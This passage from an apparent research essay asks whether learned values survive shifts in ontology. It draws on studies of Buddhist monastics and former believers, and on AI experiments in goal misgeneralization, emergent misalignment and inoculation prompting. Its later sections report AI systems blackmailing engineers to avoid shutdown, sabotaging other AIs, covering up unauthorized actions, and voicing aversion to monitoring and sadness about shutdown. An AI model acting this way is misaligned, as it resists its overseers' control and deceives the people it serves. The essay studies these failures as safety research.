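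Yet the monastics were the group most afraid of losing the self. In a larger survey, 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, rated statements such as that dying in a year's time would frighten them because their self would be destroyed. On fear of losing the self, the monastics averaged 5.74 out of 7, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Thirty Buddhist scholars, asked how a good Buddhist should answer, averaged 2.23. The monastics' overall fear of death, which also covered worries about family and punishment after death, was similar to that of most other groups. Their fear was the highest of any group only when it concerned losing the self, although the paper's abstract states that they feared death more than any other group.

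A second test asked people to imagine that they had six months to live and held the only dose of a medicine. It would give them six more months, or give a stranger with the same disease some other amount of time. Among 240 monastics, 72% would keep the medicine even if the stranger would gain more than five years. In the other groups, 34% of Hindus, 31% of nonreligious Americans and 26% of American Christians would do the same. If denying the self makes people value their own lives less, the monastics should have been less likely than the other groups to keep the medicine.

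Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still feel like lasting persons because they remember their past and imagine their future as everyone does. In a famous Tibetan autobiography, the sage Milarepa recalls being overcome with grief when he found his mother's bones, and nothing in the passage suggests that he thinks this happened to someone else. The doctrine of no-self may remove only the belief that a self continues after death. Death would then threaten the only kind of self the monastics still feel they have. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other groups did, so this explanation requires them to believe in rebirth without feeling that they themselves will be reborn.

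The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that the doctrine made anyone more afraid. Instead, people who especially fear ceasing to exist may be drawn to a teaching that promises relief. The monastics came from two monasteries, so the result is less likely to reflect one unusual community, but they all belonged to one Buddhist tradition.

The monastics' fear may depend on an older concept of the self that the doctrine never changed. It resembles extension, because they are still concerned for their own future while denying that there is a future self to be concerned about. But extension requires the value to make sense given the new beliefs, and the Buddhist scholars would say that this fear doesn't.

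### What remains after leaving a religion

People who leave a religion usually change their habits and expectations as well as their doctrine. They may stop praying, attending services or expecting judgment after death. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* predicts that their goals will suddenly become obsolete or even nonsensical, and that they will go through a deep crisis as they rebuild their preferences.

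In *Religious residue*, Van Tongeren and colleagues (2021) compared people who were religious, people who used to be and people who never had been. Across three studies with nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong, they found what they call a religious residue in former believers. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Here's how religion imprints us even when we walk away*, former believers fell between the other two groups in areas including moral attitudes, personal values and consumer behavior.

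This seems to be partial extension, with values weakening but persisting after the beliefs that accompanied them are gone. But we can't tell from an average whether that happened to each person. If current believers score 6 on some value and people who were never religious score 4, former believers could average 5 because the value weakened slightly in all of them, or because half kept it in full and half lost it. The first case would suggest that values generally fade, and the second that whether a value survives depends on what it relied on in each person.

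A middle position could arise even if nobody changed. Suppose 60% of committed believers volunteer, compared with 40% of half-hearted believers and 30% of people who were never religious. If only the half-hearted leave, 40% of former believers will volunteer, a rate between those of people who stayed and people who never belonged. Their old religion would seem to have left a residue, when they had always volunteered less than the people who stayed.

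In the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, Young describes evidence on whether people stop volunteering when they lose their religion, which Van Tongeren interprets as "lingering effects of prosociality". Young also points out that many nonreligious people volunteer. People may keep volunteering because it is part of their social identity, whatever they believe about God.

If Young's explanation is right, the persistence is real but doesn't necessarily show that people kept their original reasons. Researchers writing for Religion News Service explain that religion influences values by affecting how people interpret the world, forming habits such as prayer and churchgoing, and providing social ties. Someone who began volunteering because they believed God wanted it may now do it for the company of other volunteers. The volunteering then continues because it serves other values,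 and the original reason may be gone. A survey that counts hours of volunteering would not detect this change.

People may also lose only some of their beliefs. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) examined negative religious beliefs that linger after people leave religion. A person who no longer identifies as religious but still half expects to be punished after death has a reason to keep some of the old rules. In that case, part of the old ontology has survived and still supports those values.

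### Whether people resolve these crises or ignore them

Wei Dai doubts that people deal with such crises at all. In *Ontological crisis in humans*, he argues that when we learn new physics, we keep our old ontology and our old values, and just add rules of thumb for using the new physics in limited circumstances to make better predictions. A cook can use physics to predict that a metal bowl will spark in the microwave, for example, and still judge the result as a ruined dinner without needing to know what a dinner is worth in terms of particles.

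If Dai is right, the stability of human values is poor evidence about what ontology shifts do to values, because people have seldom had to translate their values into a new ontology. Dai and Pope can agree about how people behave, but Pope thinks values are robust because people use several ontologies, while Dai thinks using several lets people put off the problem. Their views differ most when a decision depends on something the old ontology doesn't describe. For example, someone might be offered a cheap journey by a machine that destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. They can't decide by using physics to think about the machine and everyday concepts to think about themselves, so they have to work out whether what they care about would survive.

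Such decisions are rare in human life, and writers on the subject may have made the problem look easier by avoiding them. *Ontological Crises* (2018) notes that in the usual examples it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. If we judge how robust human values are by whether people still value warmth after learning about molecules, we are testing a case where the old concept has a clear counterpart in the new world model.

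One commenter on Dai's essay asked for examples of humans successfully navigating an ontological crisis, and another asked what "successfully" would mean. A reasonable standard is that the person uses the new concept when making the decisions the value is supposed to guide, and that the value still guides those decisions. The cook meets only the second condition, because the new physics affects the cook's predictions but not the cook's values. A person who adopts a new picture of the world and then stops caring about anything meets only the first.

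Dai's account fits the monastics well. They use the doctrine when someone asks how they cope with death, but their answers about the medicine suggest that they still think of themselves as lasting persons when their own lives are at stake. The account may also fit the experiments on free will, in which people's stated belief changed slightly with no clear effect on how they punished. It fits former believers less well, because many seem to have replaced the old picture in daily life but still resemble believers in some of their values. They are probably the best human evidence for extension, though the other explanations above could also account for it.

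### Professed beliefs and the concepts behind choices

A *professed belief* is what a person says they believe when asked. A value depends on the concepts used in its trigger and target, which can stay the same when a professed belief changes. If a value survives such a change, it may have adapted to a new ontology, or the concepts it depends on may not have changed. Only the first possibility supports the shard theorists' claim.

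Nichols and colleagues explain that Buddhist philosophers draw a similar distinction between *philosophical self-grasping*, a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, and *innate self-grasping*, the instinctive sense of being a self. Argument can remove the first, but on the traditional view only prolonged meditation can remove the second. None of the study's participants were long-term meditators. Long-term meditators would be a much better test if they had really lost the instinctive sense of a lasting self. If they still fear annihilation as much as other people do, the fear doesn't depend on that sense. If they fear it less, the monastics' fear probably persisted because only their professed belief had changed.

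Professed beliefs sometimes affect choices. Nichols and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which beliefs about the persistence of the self affected how much people gave to charity and how they judged punishment. But Genschow and colleagues suggest that beliefs formed by reading one text are too weak to influence behavior, and that people whose beliefs are strong enough to matter are the least likely to change them. They also suggest that someone may hold firm moral views about cheating, for example, that don't depend on their views about free will. In that case, changing the person's belief in free will would not test how robust those moral views are.

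Researchers could check whether a new concept affects people's choices by looking at decisions that don't involve the value in question. Someone who has stopped thinking of themselves as a lasting person, for example, should treat saving for old age or a painful operation next year differently from other people. If they treat these things as other people do, it isn't surprising that they still fear death. None of the studies of monastics, former believers or punishment reported such a test alongside its main result.

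People also can't edit their values directly. A monk who concludes that fear of death rests on a mistake still has the fear, and his tradition's remedy is years of meditation. A former believer can't just decide to stop feeling guilty about breaking a rule they no longer accept. Some of the values in these studies may therefore have persisted because they are hard to remove, not because people would choose to keep them. An agent that could rewrite its own values might protect them, as Turner expects, or remove the ones its new beliefs seemed to discredit.

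Fear of death is also probably not a purely learned value. Evolution gave people strong reactions to threats that don't depend on past rewards or current beliefs, and a value learned only from rewards has no such reactions to sustain it. This makes the monastics weaker evidence for shard theory than they might seem, even if their fear did survive a real change in their concept of the self. Many of them already use the doctrine to argue themselves out of the fear, so quite a few might delete it if they could.

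## What trained models show about how values generalize

To test the three views fully, researchers would take a capable agent that had learned a value, overturn the concept the value depends on, give the agent time to reflect, and see what it does. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Researchers can, however, rerun a model's training with a single change, which they can't do with monks or former believers.

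The closest experiments mostly change the model's surroundings, or the description that comes with its training examples, rather than the model's concepts. A few change a model's description of itself or let it rewrite its own values.

### Coins and corners

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it fitted both the coin and the right-hand end equally well, as the stone-gatherer's rewards fitted both glitter and carbon.

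The agent's reward history also fitted more than two goals. To find out whether the agent had learned to reach the end wall or simply to move right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The same reward history had given two parts of the agent different targets. If this agent later acquired a planner like the one Ruthenis describes, its goal might depend on which part the planner used.

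However, moving right may be a habit rather than a goal, with a trigger but no target, like the baby's first reach for the juice pouch. The agents also showed some interest in the coin, since they picked it up a little more often than they would have if it had been invisible.

Agents can also learn to pursue a means as an end. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

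In CoinRun, agents were far more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere. Agents in mazes needed more varied training, and kept using location as a guide until the reward had appeared over quite a large area. These results support Turner's plan to penalize the robot for approaching decoys, as long as the trainers know which features to separate.

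An agent might instead separate the features itself. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in levels of the game where the coin had moved, and came to pursue the coin. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the wall are separate, but not which of them had earned the earlier reward, so its preference for the coin must have come from the learning algorithm, which its designers built to extrapolate concepts. This is encouraging for the trade-off Byrnes describes, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training.

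### Yellow lines and red channels

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to have learned to value yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a better explanation after training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. The agents differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and its training levels. They received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent could find the yellow line using either one. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these agents relied on the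 green grid, where both objects show up, while those that chose the gem relied on the red grid, where a pure green line doesn't show up.

The explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between a green line and a red one accounted for only 56% of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line. But if the explanation is roughly right, the agent's target was neither "yellow" nor "line". Those were the researchers' concepts, and the agent seemed to use one of them because the test offered only a yellow thing and a line. We could make the same mistake about the stone-gatherer, who might have been tracking a feature we would never think to name.

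Luck can also matter a lot for these agents. Of 512 that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way well. But real scenes rarely contain pure colors, and a larger network trained on varied images may form concepts closer to human ones.

### A network that sometimes wants cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) looked inside one of Langosco's maze networks, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. The researchers tried to predict which it would do in about 5,000 mazes. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with more than a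 third fewer errors.

The straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps. An agent that cared only about the length of the journey would have no reason to use it. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, much as a nearby bag activates the wish for pretzels. But a network that estimates journey lengths badly would also rely on straight-line distance. It could have a single fixed ranking in which cheese beats the corner whenever it seems close enough, and U(s) would then describe it just as well as U(s, c).

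The evidence about the target is better. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer of the network tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced the activity of these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation in one channel often sent the network to an empty spot.

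The edits affected the trigger too. When the copied activity placed the cheese near the training corner, the network went there, but when it placed the cheese far away, the network did not. One representation therefore seems to supply both the target and part of the trigger, so changing it could damage both at once. Mini and colleagues made such changes by hand and did not test changes caused by further learning.

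### Flawed code with and without a reason

Reinterpretation predicts that describing the same training examples differently can change what a model learns from them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished models, meaning they trained them further on a small set of examples. Each example paired a request for code with an answer containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior is called *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

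*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeats the comparison with GPT-4.1, using three training runs for each set of examples. When the training answers came from Claude, Anthropic's model, the shares of misaligned answers were:

| Training examples | Ordinary test | Test with a reminder of the teaching context |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Flawed code for teaching | 0.6% | 7.3% |

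The teaching context could have changed the target, so that the model learned to help teachers instead of harming users, or only the trigger, leaving a harmful tendency that becomes active when teaching comes up. The result with the reminder suggests some hidden tendency, but 7.3% is only a sixth of 43.9%, so most of the harmful tendency seems never to have formed. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the reminder brought out almost nothing (0.05%).

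Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the teaching version write insecure code about as often as the others. Yet this narrow habit spread widely under one description and hardly at all under the other. This is good evidence that a description given during training can determine how far a behavior spreads, but it doesn't show whether the description works by changing which concept the model uses.

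*Re-Emergent Misalignment* favors another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60). This would be expected if safety training erodes, though a badly aligned model also has less alignment to lose. Erosion does not easily explain why training on the same code would do so much less damage when the code is for a class. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes a third account, in which general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehavior confined to code and fits the training data better. Training would then produce general misalignment by default unless something in the examples made it unnecessary.

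The effect is also less reliable than it appears from the GPT-4.1 figures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 open-weight models became consistently misaligned, mostly at the largest sizes. In another study it cites, the teaching version also made models significantly worse than before. But GPT-4o shows the effect reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, its misalignment rose on all six tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on deception. The model may therefore have learned the flawed code more as an example of hiding something than of malice.

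A behavior can spread through concepts that have nothing to do with harm. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The model's views on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste shifted in the same political direction. It seems to have generalized through a category it already had, such as "conservative" or "progressive". But opinions on these subjects also go together in training text, so GPT-4.1 may only have become better at predicting what a certain kind of person would write. Showing that it had acquired a value would require testing whether the shift affects its choices as well as its opinions.

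### Asking for the behavior in advance

Tan and colleagues turned the teaching result into a general technique, which they call *inoculation prompting*. In one test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Before each example they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When they removed the instruction and asked about other things, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they repeated the test with the same training answers but an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in ordinary Spanish.

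The technique also works on emergent misalignment. Models trained on flawed code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code but very rarely misbehaved in other ways. An instruction that described the coding task but not the flaws did not help, so the content of the instruction matters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behavior less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In a simple model, each example raises a behavior's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that behavior. Suppose the network gives a Spanish answer probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The increase is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about 20 times smaller. Turner's argument from job security relies on the same effect.

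If this is the mechanism, anything that makes a behavior expected should work, whether or not it gives the model a different concept. An experiment by Tan and colleagues points that way. They told one model that it loved owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model's rate of naming the owl as its favorite animal rose from about 10% to 25%. Adding "You hate owls" during training prevented the rise, but telling the model that it loved birds did not, so the word "owl" mattered more than the attitude.

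A further experiment directly tests whether what a model has already learned affects how it generalizes. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers, all with the instruction "You are Alice", and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When the second-stage instruction was "You are a helpful assistant" instead, the German spread to Bob. It also spread to Bob when they skipped the first stage, because the model had not learned to associate Alice with German. In a variant where Alice wrote in capitals, her name was a much less effective inoculation.

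What the model had already learned about Alice determined how widely it generalized from the same later training. This is close to what reinterpretation predicts, but the model learned about Alice before that training, whereas in an ontology shift the agent learns the value first and the new concept afterwards.

Inoculation may also leave a value in place with a narrower trigger. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought back misaligned answers from inoculated models. "You write insecure code" and, to the surprise of Tan and colleagues, "You write secure code" also brought back some. Developers who tested such a model only in ordinary situations would conclude that it lacked the tendency, and they could not easily foresee which situations would activate it. All these experiments trained models to imitate examples, so it is less clear how the results apply to values learned through reinforcement.

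### Reasons and cases

Developers can also put the description into the answers themselves, by having the model explain why it acts as it does. Anthropic tests Claude with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage a competing AI's work or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in these tests:

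| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

In the advice examples, Claude helped people think through whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude had nothing at stake and took no action itself. Training on these examples still worked as well on the test dilemmas as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, and it did better on a broader set of automated tests. Models trained only on similar dilemmas could do well on the test dilemmas and still misbehave elsewhere. In terms of U(s, c), training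 on cases seems to have strengthened a value near the training situations, while training on reasons seems to have made it active in many more.

It is hard to be sure that the reasons caused the improvement. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. But the rewriting could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons given for them. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation and remove only the reasons.

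Surprise could also explain part of the result. Claude wrote the plain examples of good behavior without special instructions, so they were close to what it would have done anyway and left little for training to change. The improved answers were further from its habits. Kutasov and colleagues also report that training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehavior more when an instruction to be ruthless came before them. This is the reverse of inoculation, because the instruction makes good behavior less expected.

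Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Even so, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that work on Claude's character often affects only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

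Both accounts can be true. Kutasov and colleagues compared methods on fixed tests, while Lindsey's team investigates failures that turn up during training and use. The best available method can still fail to cover many situations. The failures fit the view that learned values are context-bound, but they could also occur if the character training had generalized well and later training on other tasks had rewarded misconduct.

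### What a model takes itself to be

Some of Claude's good behavior seems to depend on its name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a sabotage scenario when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in the scenario another name. They think the model then reverts to what it learned about AIs before its safety training, much of it from science fiction. A different name could also make the scenario seem more like a story. The model would then be writing a character, and its behavior would be weak evidence about its values.

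To change those expectations, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With enough of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But the models still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, as did Claude Opus 4.5.

That gap matters because Anthropic's 2026 constitution asks Claude to think afresh about what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself. Turner's robot faces a similar task when it discovers that it is a server farm. A model could learn to give thoughtful answers about Claude's continuity without applying them to whatever it represents as "you", just as the monks could say there is no self and still fear losing it.

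An experiment by Chua and colleagues (2026) may be the closest so far to an ontology shift, because their models already had values when training changed what they said about themselves. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed sadness about shutdown, an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, and they claimed to deserve moral consideration. The training text contained none of this explicitly. The change was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

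The models remained cooperative and helpful on practical tasks, so their old values seem to have carried over, while the new self-description added new ones. None of the three views is mainly about cases where a change of concept adds values.

The models may be repeating an association from human writing rather than working out what a conscious AI would want. In most human writing, conscious characters want to go on living, and a model that has learned to speak as one of them will express the same wish. Researchers could check this by training models on text in which conscious AIs are content to be shut down. If the sadness disappeared, it probably came from the association and not from the idea of being conscious. The results also cover only what models say, so they don't show that a model would give up anything to keep its memory.

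### Models that rewrite their own values

These experiments mostly leave out reflection, which is part of an ontology shift. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tests a simple form of it by letting models repeatedly revise their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model from the first revision, and they persisted through more than 100 changes. No model adopted values that favored deception, manipulation or harm.

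This seems to count against Soares's expectation that reflection breaks values up. But a blind judge couldn't distinguish GPT-4o's more than 100 revisions from the versions before them, so the model may have kept its list of values because it had little reason to change it. A word like "honesty" can also stay on the list while the model changes what it counts as honest, and only a test of behavior would reveal that.

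*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) measured how well agents solved programming problems when they started with different values, such as openness or conservation, with ten runs for each. The spread in average final scores was three times as wide when values were fixed as when agents could revise them. Revision lowered the scores of agents that started with openness and raised the scores of those that started with conservation. If small differences in starting values led to very different results, as Soares expects, revision should have widened the spread. However, the agents were trying to raise their scores, which may have pushed them all towards whatever guidance worked. Agents with different values can also reach similar scores.

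Another approach is to change an agent's description of itself and then change it back. *Layered Mutability* (2026) compares four conditions: the original description, an edited one, the edited one with memories the agent built up under it, and the original one with those same memories. The edit changed only whether the agent should answer cautiously or decisively. Researchers could use the same design to edit the description of what the agent is, and give the agent choices that require it to give something up. If a wish for continuity disappeared when the original description was restored, the wish would depend on the description. If it persisted only in agents that kept their memories, it would have come to depend on something they learned while the edit was in place.
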